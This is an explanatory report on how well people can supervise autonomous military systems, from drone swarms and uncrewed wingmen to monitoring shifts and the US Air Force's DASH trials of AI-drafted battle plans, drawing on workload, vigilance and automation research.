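The team called this person the swarm commander. In the Oregon State University podcast interview *How many robots can a single human supervise?*, Julie Adams, a computer scientist at the university, compares the job to that of a quarterback, who picks a prepared play and adjusts it to the weather and the opposing defence. A play, called a "tactic" in the team's software, is a ready-made behaviour such as surveying a building or cordoning off an area.

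Before a mission, the team writes a plan made up of many tactics and tests it in simulation. The plan has phases, and the commander starts each one with a signal. Typically, vehicles first look over the outsides of the buildings for information. The next phase is to locate an important target using what they found, and the last is to secure it.

If something comes up that the plan doesn't cover, the commander issues a play directly. To survey a building, for instance, the commander points at it on the display, chooses the tactic, and accepts or changes the default settings. A program called the dispatcher then picks nearby vehicles with suitable cameras. Each vehicle plans its own route and avoids obstacles. A drone with a low battery can request a replacement and fly home without input from the commander.

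The commander wears a virtual-reality headset that shows a three-dimensional model of the town. Each vehicle appears as an icon, and pointing at it brings up its battery level, radio link, equipment and current task. The commander can stop a vehicle, recall it, or nudge it if it is stuck. The commander is therefore on the loop for most of what the vehicles do, because a vehicle with a task carries on unless someone intervenes.

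DARPA used printed markers called AprilTags, which look a little like QR codes, to represent civilians, enemy fighters, explosives and other things a swarm might find. When a vehicle's camera read a tag, software looked up what the tag stood for and triggered any required response. The two sides exchanged simulated attacks over Bluetooth. A hostile tag could "neutralise" a vehicle that came too close, which then had to stop its task until a "medic" revived it.

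### Two commanders at Fort Campbell

Adams and her co-authors collected their data at the final exercise, at Fort Campbell on the Kentucky–Tennessee border. Two commanders took turns. Both had helped develop the system, had been on the project since 2017, and used the interface for several hours a week. The data cover twelve shifts, four in a hotel conference room on a rainy day with only simulated vehicles and eight in the mock town.

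The "100" in the title includes simulated vehicles. On the main days of data collection, the swarm had between 81 and 93 real vehicles, plus simulated ones that the commander handled in the same way. On 16 November, one commander deployed 103 different vehicles during a two-hour shift, but only 91 real ones were available, so at least 12 of the 103 were simulated. The largest real swarm, of 140 vehicles, had both commanders working at once.

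The "single human" was also part of a larger crew. Other people changed batteries, watched for safety hazards in the field and ran the dispatcher, and a team leader told the commander which plays to issue. Only the commander directed the swarm, but other crew members may have done much of the monitoring.

About every ten minutes, an experimenter asked the commander to rate five kinds of workload (cognitive, visual, auditory, speech and physical) from 1 to 7, along with stress and fatigue. A chest strap recorded heart rate, breathing and posture, a microphone recorded speech, and a meter recorded the noise in the room. Neural networks estimated the separate kinds of workload from 30-second stretches of these data, and the algorithm combined the estimates into an overall score, updated every five seconds. A score of 60 or more counted as overload, and 25 or less as underload, meaning too little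 to do.

The measurements had some large gaps. The eye tracker didn't fit with the headset, so Adams and colleagues used a constant average for visual workload, taken from an earlier model of a person supervising one uncrewed aircraft. The noise meter repeatedly stopped working, so they replaced the missing readings with random values drawn around the average. The visual gap matters most because watching a swarm is largely a visual task, and a constant average can't show when the commander had too much to look at.

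### Frequent but brief overload

Of the 12,181 usable estimates, 377 (3.1%) were in the overload range, equivalent to about half an hour out of 17 hours. (The paper gives 3.19%, apparently because it divides the overload estimates by the normal ones instead of by the total.) Overload occurred in eight of the twelve shifts, and the longest spell lasted 4 minutes and 15 seconds. No estimate was in the underload range.

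Adams said in Oregon State University's *One Person Can Supervise a Swarm of 100+ Robots, Study Finds* that workload crossed the threshold "frequently, but just for a few minutes at a time". The commanders completed their missions, which is an achievement given the failing networks, the unheated building and gusts stronger than the team had ever flown in.

The causes of overload are more informative than the percentage. Distinguished visitors invited by DARPA attended on 16 November, and the team wanted every vehicle moving while they watched. The commander launched all the vehicles at once, and many blocked each other's paths. A commander would normally wait for the vehicles to resolve the jams themselves, but this one began clearing them manually. In the 35 minutes before most of the visitors left, 16% of the workload estimates indicated overload, compared with 5% afterwards.

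The exercise's highest score came seven minutes into that shift, when the commander was trying to find out which vehicles were still stuck and whether the ones coming back had finished their tasks or been neutralised. Later in the shift, the score peaked again for 3 minutes and 35 seconds while the commander was working out how many vehicles were still active and how many needed new batteries. Both peaks came from the core task of supervision, establishing what the swarm was doing.

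The longest spell came the next day, when the radio network kept failing and the commander was creating new tactics that the system did not carry out. Adams told the Oregon State University podcast that workload generally rose while a commander prepared a play and dropped significantly once it was under way. Launching a finished mission plan hardly changed workload.

The number of vehicles was a poor guide to overload, as this selection of shifts from the data of Adams and colleagues shows.

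| Shift | Vehicles | Commander measured | Share of estimates in overload |
|---|---|---|---|
| 11 November, 15:00 | 26 simulated | A | 9.5% |
| 14 November, 08:00 | 93 real, plus simulated | A | 0.5% |
| 16 November, 10:00 | 91 real, 30 simulated | B | 7.7% |
| 17 November, 12:00 | Varied because of network failures | B | 6.1% |
| 18 November, 13:30 | 140 real, 50 simulated | A, sharing the work with B | 0% |

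Commander A's worst shift, in the hotel, had only 26 vehicles, all simulated. Three days later, the same person spent far less time in overload with 93 real vehicles. The comparison is rough, because practice may explain some of the difference and the speech data from the hotel are missing, but it fits the commanders' own accounts. Commander A reported feeling "red lined" when unable to trust the software to choose vehicles. During some shifts, the dispatcher would assign real drones as readily as simulated ones, so the commander had to pick out simulated drones one at a time, knowing that a mistake could endanger the safety crew standing near the real ones.

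The 3.1% is also less precise than it looks. Stress raises heart rate and breathing, which the algorithm partly counts as physical work, so some of the overload on the visitors' day may have been nerves. The missing visual data, however, could hide real overload. The commanders' own ratings averaged 33 out of 100, against about 47 for the algorithm, but asking people every ten minutes misses short peaks. On 17 November, the one scheduled rating that coincided with a high estimate never took place because of a distraction.

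### Would a commander have caught a mistake?

The exercises did not test whether commanders would notice errors. Adams and colleagues did not plant wrong targets or faulty vehicles, and they did not count the errors that commanders caught or missed. They say that the commanders completed the missions but give no mission scores. On the visitors' day, the stated goals were to put every working vehicle in the launch area, deploy them all immediately and keep activity high, which a commander could do without catching any errors.

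The nearest thing to a test happened by accident on 17 November. At 13:31 the commander launched a mission plan in strong wind, and drones of an older model began to fall almost immediately. The commander's display was not receiving data from the vehicles, so the commander couldn't issue the recall that teammates were asking for. The team restored the data, and the recall orders began at 13:37. Although the commander had the authority to stop the drones and people were reporting the fault, starting the recall took about six minutes, a large part of the flight for a drone with a battery life of 10 to 20 minutes.

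The vehicles' reported positions were also sometimes half a minute or more out of date, but the commanders kept issuing tasks. "We were flying blind," Commander A recalled. Vehicles lost contact when they went behind or inside buildings. An enemy could make such losses of contact much more common, as jamming has done in Ukraine.

Recognising a wrong target would have been harder still. The commander normally saw an icon that the software had selected after reading a tag, not the scene. The team had tried live video in earlier exercises but found it of little use outdoors, because the images were poor and bandwidth was limited. Indoors there was no connection. If the software had labelled a civilian as an enemy, the commander would have seen an enemy icon, much as the officers on the Vincennes saw the label "F-14" on their large screen.

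In the exercise this hardly mattered, because DARPA had chosen tags that cameras could read easily. This simplified identification, the hardest part of the commanders' job. Adams and her co-authors acknowledge that a system identifying real objects would make more mistakes, and that showing the commander the software's confidence level might add to the workload.

### Fan-out: how many machines can one person manage?

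Researchers call the number of machines one operator can manage at once "fan-out". The standard formula, which Taranta and colleagues trace to Dan Olsen and Michael Goodrich, uses two quantities. Interaction time is how long the operator needs to attend to a machine. Neglect time is how long the machine can then run by itself before its performance becomes unacceptable.

Suppose an operator has just finished with one robot. It can run unattended for the whole neglect time, which leaves the operator free to serve others. The number of others is the neglect time divided by the interaction time. Adding back the first robot gives

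fan-out = (neglect time ÷ interaction time) + 1.

If a robot can run alone for 300 seconds and then needs 30 seconds of attention, fan-out is 300 ÷ 30 + 1 = 11. Each robot needs the operator for 30 seconds of every 330-second cycle, so 11 robots take up all of the operator's time.

Eleven is an upper limit because the formula assumes identical robots with independent tasks, and an operator who moves straight from one robot to the next and always knows at once what is wrong. *Predicting Controller Capacity in Supervisory Control of Multiple UAV's*, a set of slides by three MIT students (Corbin, Kunzi and Yue, 2009), lists three reasons a robot may have to wait in practice: the operator is still understanding and solving its problem, is busy with other robots, or has not yet responded to a new situation.

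The slides summarise work by Cummings and Mitchell (2008), in *Predicting Controller Capacity in Remote Supervision of Multiple Unmanned Vehicles*, who added these waits to the prediction. In a simplified version of their correction, each interaction comes with an extra 30 seconds of waiting that the operator can't use for anything else. Then

fan-out = 300 ÷ (30 + 30) + 1 = 6.

In the example, a half-minute delay cuts the number of robots one operator can handle from eleven to six. In a simulation of several identical, independent drones, Cummings and Mitchell found that waiting reduced predicted capacity by up to 67%, mainly because of lost situation awareness. The reduction was still 36% in a highly automated system that used management by exception, where the operator steps in only when something needs attention. Reductions of 67% and 36% would cut the eleven robots to about four and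 seven, respectively.

The result for management by exception is especially relevant to military supervision because this arrangement resembles having a human on the loop. Automation had removed most of the routine interactions, which should have shortened the queue, but the operator still needed time to notice that a machine needed help.

### How a swarm gets around the limit

A swarm commander can exceed these numbers because a play doesn't require interacting with each vehicle. Sending twenty drones to survey a building takes about as much effort as sending five, provided the dispatcher chooses which ones to send. If the limit is eleven and it applies to groups, one commander could supervise 110 vehicles in groups of ten.

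Taranta and colleagues describe how an operator's effort grows with the number of robots. When each robot is commanded individually, doubling their number doubles the effort if they work independently, and can more than double it if they have to cooperate closely. For example, when two robots push the corners of a box, the operator has to keep switching between them to keep the box straight. With plays, software handles this coordination, and the operator's effort depends mainly on how many plays are running.

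The drawback is that the commander no longer supervises individual vehicles. Fan-out assumes that every robot has to meet a standard and that the operator returns to each one before it falls below that standard. In a swarm, the commander applies the standard to the group. If one drone in twenty gets lost, the other nineteen can still survey the building, and the commander may never need to know.

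This is a sensible trade for searching a building. It is much less sensible for using force, because nineteen drones that behave correctly do not make up for one that attacks a civilian. Someone supervising armed swarms would have to check each attack, which would again limit how many vehicles one person could supervise. Even a ten-second look at each of 100 vehicles takes nearly 17 minutes, so some of the drones at Fort Campbell would have run out of battery before the commander got to them.

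The limit also applies again when the automation fails. If ten vehicles get stuck at once and each needs 30 seconds, the last one waits four and a half minutes for attention. Both commanders in the study by Adams and colleagues said that having to choose individual vehicles increased their workload, and one called it "not only tedious, but error prone". While choosing vehicles, they couldn't attend to anything at a higher level. A force that sizes its crews for normal operation will therefore have too few people when supervision matters most.

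### When the size of the swarm changes

Swarms rarely stay the same size during a mission, because vehicles break down, lose contact or join partway through. At Fort Campbell, hostile tags removed many of them soon after launch. *Effects of Swarm Size Variability on Operator Workload* (Hunt, Landowska and colleagues, 2026) tested how such changes affect someone watching a swarm. Thirty-four online volunteers watched seven-second clips of 4 to 24 simulated drones in four colours. In every clip one drone vanished, and the participant had to report its colour and then rate their workload from 1 to 7.

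Small changes in swarm size between clips hardly affected accuracy but did affect how hard the task felt. Participants tended to report a higher workload for a swarm of a given size when the previous clip had shown two more drones than when it had shown the same number. Hunt and colleagues call this "workload residue". After a small increase, reported workload was the same or lower, as if participants had adjusted gradually to the larger swarm.

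When the number of drones changed by eight or more, by contrast, accuracy fell after increases and rose after decreases, while the differences in reported workload mostly disappeared. Hunt and colleagues suggest that a big change causes a mental reset. This is speculative, and in one statement of their hypothesis they had predicted that larger changes would move workload further from the baseline. They present averages and standard errors without significance tests, and describe the results of the first experiment as "modest but promising".

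If the pattern holds, though, workload is an unreliable way to judge supervision, because people missed more disappearances after a large increase without reporting an unusually high workload.

Unlike the field exercise, the experiment measures detection, but only a very simple kind. The participants knew that a drone would vanish in every clip, and they had nothing else to do. Real faults are rarer, and no one asks the operator about them. Hunt and colleagues themselves point out that software could handle most of this monitoring.

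### Decision support for 28 soldiers

Software can also help people coordinate with much smaller numbers of robots. Mullins and Fiore (2025), in *A Cognitive Efficiency Approach to Assessing Workload-Performance Trade-Offs in Human-Autonomy Teams*, studied 28 US soldiers in simulated combat, divided into two teams of two seven-person squads. Each squad operated one crewed vehicle and two robotic ones, with three drivers, three gunners and a commander who directed the action through plays. Because each squad had more people than vehicles, the trial does not show whether one person can run a swarm.

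Each team completed ten missions. In half of them, a decision-support system alerted soldiers when it might help to switch tasks or call a play, and a tool let them reassign work among themselves. Mullins and Fiore measured workload with most of the NASA-TLX questionnaire and performance by how long the mission took. They converted both to standard deviations from the average, then subtracted workload from performance to get a score they call cognitive efficiency. A team that performed one standard deviation better than average, with workload half a standard deviation above average, would score +0.5.

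The score was about half a standard deviation higher with decision support. It can rise even when workload rises, as long as performance improves more, so the higher score does not mean that the soldiers had less to think about. Mullins and Fiore argue that accepting more workload for better performance can be worthwhile. They are probably right, but that differs from the Army's promise to lighten soldiers' cognitive load.

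The benefit also varied by role, with drivers and gunners gaining about equally and commanders gaining much less. Mullins and Fiore suggest that commanders gained less because they still had to evaluate the system's suggestions before passing them on to the squad. A smaller benefit is roughly what one would expect if commanders were genuinely checking the suggestions, but the trial did not measure whether they were.

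Most of the gain came from one team. Its average score rose from −0.70 to 0.00, while the other team's rose only from −0.27 to −0.07. The members of the team that gained more knew each other less well, and Mullins and Fiore think the system made up for this. With only two teams, it is hard to separate the effect of familiarity from that of other differences between them.

Mission duration is a limited measure of supervision, because a squad that accepts every suggestion without checking it will finish sooner and may score higher, at least until a suggestion is badly wrong. The soldiers used more words associated with insight when they had decision support, which may mean they were thinking harder about the task. The researchers had also treated an increase in words about what the soldiers could see as a possible sign of better situation awareness, but the soldiers did not use significantly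 more of these words.

### Uncrewed wingmen

Pilots may soon have a similar job in much more dangerous conditions. Collaborative Combat Aircraft (CCAs) are uncrewed aircraft meant to fly alongside a crewed fighter and take direction from its pilot. UK Defence Journal reported that US Navy F-35 pilots have already controlled several at once in a simulator, using tablets while flying their own missions. NAVAIR's *F-35 pilots and Navy Collaborative Combat Aircraft hone tactics* presents the event as a way to develop tactics.

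No workload results from pilots directing CCAs in real flight appear to be public, and the published simulator results are limited. In one study, pilots flew their own fighter while supervising four CCAs, and their self-reported workload did not vary with how similar the four aircraft were. This result does not show how many aircraft a pilot can supervise. The fan-out formula would probably overestimate that number, because it assumes that the operator has no other job. In *Effects of Human-Machine Interface Recommendation Accuracy on Trust*, Scielzo and Lin (2025), who work for CAE, a company that sells military training, describe the effect of trust on pilots and missions as a key research gap.

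A virtual-reality experiment with 40 military aircrew measured both errors and workload. To prepare for working with uncrewed aircraft, one group had 45 minutes of computer-based practice at validating targets, while a control group had none. The practice significantly reduced errors and response times. Perceived workload fell by a similar amount in both groups, so workload ratings alone would not have shown that one group had become better at checking targets.

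## Long monitoring shifts: when the load is too low

Unlike the swarm commanders at Fort Campbell, drone crews often have little to do. MIT News reported that operators of the Predator, an armed American drone, worked shifts of up to 12 hours and spent most of that time watching and waiting. In *Using Variable-Rate Alerting to Counter Boredom in Human Supervisory Control*, Mkrtchyan, Macbeth and colleagues quote a Predator pilot who described "12 hours sitting on a house trying to stay awake until someone walks out". More automation would leave such a pilot with even less to do.

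### The vigilance decrement

During the Second World War, radar operators on British patrol aircraft were missing submarines, and the Royal Air Force wanted to know how long a person could keep a reliable watch. The psychologist Norman Mackworth built a dial whose pointer moved in small regular steps and occasionally jumped twice as far. Volunteers watched it for two hours and reported the double jumps. They missed more jumps after the first half hour. Psychologists call this decline in detecting rare events the vigilance decrement.

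There are two main explanations for why monitoring gets worse over a long shift. One is that a dull task lowers arousal until the watcher is barely awake. The other is that watching for rare signals is hard work and exhausts attention. Mkrtchyan and colleagues cite research on both sides. The remedy depends on the cause, because a drowsy watcher may need more to do, while one whose attention is exhausted needs a rest.

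Researchers also disagree about how far the vigilance decrement carries over from the laboratory to real jobs, as *Vigilance and Automation* (Wohleber, 2019) describes. Sceptics point out that people in monitoring jobs often get breaks, and that laboratory displays may be unusually boring and give people little control. Others argue that the problem should grow because automation turns more operators into monitors, however good the display is.

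### Four hours with almost nothing to do

*Boredom and Distraction in Multiple Unmanned Vehicle Supervisory Control* (Mastracchio, Cummings and colleagues, 2013) examines how people behave in such a job. Hart's master's thesis from the same MIT laboratory, *Assessing the Impact of Low Workload in Supervisory Control* (2010), gives a fuller account of what is evidently the same experiment.

Hart tested 39 people, three at a time, in a mock control room, and got complete data from 30. Their average age was 23, and 43% had military experience. For four hours, each person supervised four simulated vehicles on a mission to find, track and destroy targets. Software assigned the vehicles to tasks. The participants chose areas to search, identified targets, reviewed the software's plans and approved missile launches.

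The mission was slow. A vehicle needed almost an hour to cross the map, and participants had only four targets to find, with a new one becoming detectable each hour. The software prompted participants to review its plan every 10, 20 or 30 minutes, depending on their group. They had snacks and magazines, and could use their phones and the internet or talk to each other. The best performer would win a $250 gift card.

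The required work took up an average of 1.87% of the session, or about four and a half minutes. Participants spent 11.4% of the session, about 27 minutes, working in the interface because they added searches and replanned without being asked. The group prompted most often had more required work, but all three groups were about equally busy.

Hart found from video recordings that participants gave the interface their full attention 34% of the time. They watched it while doing something else, such as eating, another 22% of the time and ignored it for the remaining 44%. Full attention declined over the first three hours and then levelled off.

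This did surprisingly little damage to the best scores. Hart ranked people by how quickly they found targets and destroyed hostile ones, and how many. These are the top eight:

| Rank | Full attention | Divided attention | Distracted | Time spent working in the interface |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 75% | 13% | 12% | 15% |
| 2 | 45% | 18% | 37% | 15% |
| 3 | 51% | 26% | 23% | 16% |
| 4 | 31% | 26% | 43% | 7% |
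| 5 | 56% | 9% | 35% | 13% |
| 6 | 21% | 9% | 70% | 12% |
| 7 | 17% | 15% | 69% | 9% |
| 8 | 41% | 23% | 36% | 17% |

The winner, a 19-year-old student, hardly spoke and rarely looked away from the screen. The runner-up argued about politics for about two hours, but turned back to his screen roughly 42 times an hour. Mastracchio and colleagues conclude that people can manage the distraction of a boring job by switching their attention efficiently.

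MIT News went further and reported that operators performed better with a little distraction. The experiment can't show that, because everyone had the same distractions available and chose how much time to spend on them. Across all participants, those who paid more attention tended to score better, although the correlation was modest (0.37) and just short of the usual threshold for statistical significance.

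The runner-up's strategy also depended on the mission being slow. He glanced 42 times an hour, or once every 86 seconds on average. The Patriot crew had about one minute to act before it fired on the Tornado. If he had faced an emergency with a one-minute limit, and his glances had been instantaneous and evenly spaced, he would have missed the whole minute about 30% of the time. Longer glances would lower that figure, and irregular ones would raise it.

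The experiment shows more clearly that participants' visual attention declined than that their responses did. Mastracchio and colleagues write that reaction times "generally decreased" over the four hours, which, taken literally, means that people got faster as their attention fell. Practice might explain that. The scores reward speed at finding and destroying targets, and don't measure whether a participant would have noticed a mistake by the software.

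### Three ways to fail in an emergency

A supervisor has to notice a rare emergency, understand it, and respond. Taking away routine work can make all three harder, because a bored supervisor may look elsewhere and the out-of-the-loop problem reduces both awareness and skill.

Testing whether operators understand what they see requires asking them questions, because a camera can only show whether they are looking. In Hart's experiment, participants answered occasional questions about the mission in a chat window. Those who spent more time working in the interface answered less accurately (a correlation of −0.50), even though they found and destroyed targets faster. Hart tested many correlations, so this one may be a fluke, but it fits the complaint that Patriot crews watched their screens without taking in what was on them.

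Skill loss is harder to study because it takes longer to develop than a short experiment allows. Hart's participants had trained for only an hour or two, so they had little skill to lose. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) argue in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* that long use of automation wears down the abilities needed to oversee it. They describe software developers who become "cognitively distant" from the AI-written code they are supposed to review. Their position paper is about AI agents and includes no measurements of military crews. The problem may be worse for operators who join after the automation arrives, because they may never have learned the manual task.

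### Better routine performance, worse recovery

In *Absence of DOA Effect But No Proper Test of the Lumberjack Effect*, Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues defend their 2014 meta-analysis of 18 experiments. They divide a task into four stages: gathering information, analysing it, choosing an action and carrying it out. The degree of automation (DOA) rises when the machine does more of the work within a stage or takes over later stages.

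For each experiment, the meta-analysis ranked the versions of the system from least to most automated and tested whether each outcome rose or fell along that ranking. The measure was Kendall's tau, which is 1 if the outcome always rises with automation, −1 if it always falls, and 0 if there is no trend. The averages were:

- +0.51 for performance while the automation worked
- −0.24 for workload
- −0.34 for performance when the automation failed and people had to take over
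- −0.29 for situation awareness

Wickens and colleagues call this the lumberjack effect, because the taller the tree, the harder it falls. The costs were most likely to appear when the machine went beyond analysing information and chose the action. A display that recommends shooting down an aircraft would therefore be riskier than one that only flags it as suspicious.

The workload result is the weakest of the four and fell just short of the researchers' threshold for statistical significance. The experiments therefore give weaker evidence for the lighter cognitive load that armed forces advertise than for the loss of awareness that comes with it.

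*Task partitioning effects in semi automated human machine system performance* (2014) describes a flight experiment that supports a similar conclusion. A computer found and identified the target, and the pilot either controlled weapon release or left that to the computer too. Pilots who controlled weapon release responded faster on a separate monitoring task. This suggests that having a real task keeps people alert, though it doesn't show that they judged the targets any better.

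### The nuclear control room objection

Jamieson and Skraaning (2020) pose the most serious challenge in *The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings*. They looked for the trade-off among expert operators in a full-scale nuclear control room simulator and didn't find it. More automation did not worsen the operators' handling of failures, and it improved their situation awareness on the study's own measure. Jamieson and Skraaning had already argued that complex systems differ in kind from simple ones, so results from simple laboratory tasks may not predict what happens in complex systems.

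Wickens and colleagues replied that the study had tested a failure of the simulated plant rather than of the automation. A valve in the plant stuck, but the software that guided the operators through their procedures kept working, so it is not surprising that the software helped. They also objected that the awareness measure tested whether operators knew which readings mattered, not what the readings were. With eight crews in each condition, the study might have missed a real effect, and the operators' own ratings suggested that automation put them out of the loop.

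The point about the valve seems right and is the one that matters for weapons. An automated system can help greatly when an engine fails or a missile arrives, yet leave its supervisor unable to tell that the system itself has made a mistake. The nuclear study is evidence about how automation helps with problems outside the system. But Wickens and colleagues concede that their 18 experiments lacked real operators in complex settings, and they say the question remains open. The two groups have continued to argue, largely over what should count as an automation failure.

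Research on transport is also inconclusive. Balfe's *Impact of Automation* found that perceived workload in railway signalling fell as automation increased, even during disruptions, and that performance varied least between people at the highest level of automation. *Effect of Partially Automated Driving on Mental Workload, Visual Behavior and Engagement* (Vasta and Biondi, 2025) reports that some earlier studies found drivers looked away from the road much more when the automation was on, while others did not.

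### From students to drone crews

Most evidence from real crews is about how the work feels. Mastracchio and colleagues say that drone operators report significant boredom. Ricciardi's *Boredom makes me nervous* summarises a 2006 study of remote pilots, in which long periods of watching were associated with boredom, monotony and falling arousal. Hart gives a more concrete example from civil aviation, in which the pilots of a Northwest Airlines flight in 2009 lost track of where they were and flew 150 miles past their destination. None of this evidence shows how many targets or errors a drone crew misses in its tenth hour compared with its first.

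The general pattern in Hart's experiment probably applies to soldiers too, since people find other things to do when a machine requires only a few minutes of their attention in four hours. The 44% figure may not apply, because a military control room may ban phones, and a crew that knows it could kill someone has a stronger reason to concentrate than participants offered a gift card. Six of Hart's top eight participants had military experience, a much higher share than in the full group. On the other hand, a real shift can last three times as long, and crews work many in a row.

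The figure varies even between groups of students. When Mkrtchyan and colleagues ran a similar four-hour mission with nine MIT students, the students were distracted for only 12% of the time. They scored low on a test of proneness to boredom, were paid more, and had six targets to find instead of four. Any of these differences might explain the result, so a force has to measure its own crews to know how attentive they are.

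### Shorter shifts and better alerts

The obvious remedy is a shorter watch. Mackworth's volunteers kept up their early performance when they alternated half an hour of watching with half an hour of rest. Hart's participants were also most attentive in the first hour, but she didn't compare sessions of different lengths. However, covering 12 hours in half-hour turns takes at least two operators and 23 handovers, and each newcomer has to work out the situation from scratch. Rotation could therefore replace inattention with poor understanding, unless the resting operator stays close enough to follow events.

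Mkrtchyan and colleagues tested a cheaper remedy. The runner-up in Hart's experiment had done well by checking in regularly, so they played chimes through headphones to prompt people to do the same. Each of the nine students did one session with chimes and one without. The chimes made no significant difference to scores or attention, and some students were confused by prompts to pay attention when they already were. The most distracted student seemed to follow the rhythm of the chimes. He beat the group's average in the session with chimes but not in the one without, yet his own score was lower with chimes, in what was also his first session. One person's mixed result is weak support for using chimes, but the experiment wasn't a fair test of them either, because most of the students didn't need prompting.

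An alert that carries information might work better than a chime. Wang, Xing and colleagues (2026), in *Human Situational Awareness and Workload during Heterogeneous Autonomous Vehicle Hazard Monitoring*, gave 18 students and staff at Cranfield University a vest that vibrated to show where a hazard was coming from. Participants monitored a simulated self-driving car or an autonomous drone as up to three other vehicles converged on it. They rated their awareness lower and their workload higher with the drone, where hazards could come from 14 positions at three heights, than with the car, where they could come from eight positions on the ground. The vest raised participants' rated awareness without adding to their workload, even when the screens were off.

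A vibration could reach an operator who has stopped looking at the screen, but this study didn't test that, because the hazards came about ten seconds into every trial, before anyone had time to get bored. The awareness scores were also self-ratings, and Wang and colleagues cite evidence that the questionnaire they used is more closely tied to confidence than to what people know. Alerts of any kind also only help with hazards the machine has detected, so they can't warn a supervisor about a mistake the machine doesn't detect.

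### Handing work back and planting errors

Adaptive automation gives the machine more tasks when the operator is overloaded and hands tasks back when things are quiet. Conklin, Gao and North (2026), in *Platform Environment and Cognitive Load as a Cognitive Vulnerability*, propose a version for a submarine sailor who checks an AI system's analysis of cyber alerts. Earlier designs estimated workload from brain activity, heart rate or errors, but this one would use data the submarine already records, such as its depth, the number of nearby vessels and how often it has manoeuvred. The sailor would review more of the AI's reasoning in quiet periods, partly to stay in practice, and would see only the riskiest cases in busy periods.

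Conklin and colleagues have not tested the system. Its central assumption is that these conditions predict how well people review, which they describe as a hypothesis. They also warn that a sailor who gets used to the software handling most alerts may start to approve the rest without thinking.

The work handed back to supervisors also has to be useful, because busywork might keep them awake but make the system perform worse. Hart's participants in effect handed work back to themselves by inventing extra tasks. This was associated with better searching and faster destruction of targets, but the software tracked targets best when people left it alone. Each additional percentage point of time spent working in the interface was associated with about 0.6 points less tracking.

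Planted errors are the most direct remedy, because they test whether the supervisor notices errors. Airports do this by inserting images of fake weapons into the X-ray scans that screeners watch. Conklin and colleagues include a milder form, in which the system periodically makes the sailor review a case that the software would otherwise have handled alone.

Planting errors makes errors more frequent, which should help people detect them. It also provides an estimate of the "share missed", on which any count of uncaught errors depends. If an operator meets one real error a month, there are only 12 cases to judge by after a year, and the ones the operator missed may be unknown. Ten planted errors a month would add 120 known cases over the same year. If the operator misses 12 of those, the miss rate is 10%, give or take about five percentage points.

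The method is risky in a live weapon system because a crew might fire at a fake target or dismiss a real attack as another test. It is easier to use when there is time to reveal the fake before anyone acts on it, such as when an officer reviews a list of proposed targets. Planted errors are also a poor test of whether someone could take over after a breakdown. The crew has to practise for that with the automation switched off, which uses some of the labour that the automation was supposed to save.

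## The US Air Force's DASH trials: plans produced faster than people can check them

In 2025 the US Air Force ran three experiments in Las Vegas in which software drafted parts of battle plans for people to choose from. The software drafted them much faster than anyone could read them. Given enough time, a written plan should be easier to supervise than a missile battery, because people can read it before acting on it.

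The Air Force called the series DASH, short for Decision Advantage Sprint for Human-Machine Teaming. In each two-week event, programmers built tools and revised them on users' advice. The users were mostly air battle managers, who assign aircraft and weapons to tasks during an operation. According to DefenseScoop's *AI tools accelerated battle management decisions during latest Air Force DASH wargame*, the Air Force divides command and control into 52 decisions, and each DASH event addressed one of them.

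| Trial | Software teams | Military participants | What the software had to work out |
|---|---|---|---|
| DASH-1, April 2025 | 4 companies, 1 Air Force team | US and Canadian | Which actions towards something on the battlefield are possible, permitted and desirable |
| DASH-2, July 2025 | 6 companies, 1 Air Force team | US | Which available weapon system would best destroy a target |
| DASH-3, September 2025 | 6 companies, 1 Air Force team | US, Canadian and British | A course of action, meaning a sequence of steps that achieves the commander's aim |

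The official accounts come from Deb Henley, who works in public affairs for the wing that hosted the trials. *Air Force DASH sprint pioneers human-machine teaming for faster battle management decisions* (Henley, 2025) reports that the tools in DASH-1 cut average decision time by a factor of seven and produced three times as many valid solutions, with errors "on par with human error". The crews worked through a scenario without the tools and then a similar one with them, so practice may explain some of the gain.

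Henley does not name the people who judged the solutions or give their criteria. In DASH-1, recommendations had to respect limits such as the rules of engagement and the time available. By DASH-3, the Air Force called good plans "viable and tactically valid", which presumably means that a crew could carry them out and they made military sense, though such a plan could still be a poor choice.

### Accuracy "on par", with plans that would not work

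In DASH-2, the software produced a ranked list of options for a tasking order, often with reasons for the ranking. One option might combine weapons on two aircraft with an intelligence aircraft and a data link. Such a combination takes a while to put together by hand.

Henley reports in *Air Force experiments with AI, boosts battle management speed and accuracy* that the software made recommendations in less than ten seconds and offered about 30 times as many options as crews working without it. In one hour, two vendors' tools each produced over 6,000 answers to about 20 problems. Accuracy was "on par with human performance".

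Days after the Air Force published this, Major General Robert Claude, who worked on the same project, gave reporters a more cautious account. He said that people had produced three courses of action in about 16 minutes and the software ten in "roughly eight seconds", but that the software's plans "weren't necessarily completely viable" (Breaking Defense, *Air Force AI writes battle plans faster than humans can*, 2025).

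Breaking Defense calculated from Claude's numbers that the software was about 400 times faster. The software produced ten plans in eight seconds, or 1.25 a second, while people produced three in 16 minutes, or one every 320 seconds, and 1.25 × 320 = 400. Measured by the time taken to finish a set of plans, the software was 120 times faster. Colonel John Ohlund, who ran the project, told DefenseScoop that it was 16 times faster. These figures measure different things and may come from different tools, so none of them should be treated as the overall speed-up.

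Claude described the errors as subtle. In The War Zone's *Air Force AI Targeting Tests Show Promise, Despite Hallucinations*, he gave the example of a plan that chose a weapon with an infrared sensor without allowing for cloud and bad weather. This was an omission, although "hallucination" usually means that an AI system has made something up. A reviewer might spot an invented aircraft by checking the list of real ones, but to spot a missing weather check, they have to remember that weather matters for this weapon.

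Claude blamed the two-week schedule, which left no time to build in "all the checks and balances", and he expected later versions to do better. That is plausible, since Ohlund estimated that a single fix to one vendor's algorithm would have raised the share of valid recommendations from about 70% to more than 90%.

The two accounts are compatible, because people make faulty plans too. But a tool that is as accurate as people will produce many more faulty plans if it writes many more plans. At the pace Claude described, a human team writes about 11 plans an hour. If 30% are faulty, the team produces three or four faulty plans an hour. A tool that wrote 6,000 plans with the same error rate would produce 1,800 faulty ones, or 600 if the error rate fell to 10%.

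### DASH-3: 97% against 48%

DASH-3 produced the most impressive figures of the series. Henley's *Human-machine teaming in battle management* reports that the software generated courses of action in under a minute, and that 97% of those from the best tool were viable and tactically valid. People typically took about 19 minutes, and only 48% of their plans met the same standard.

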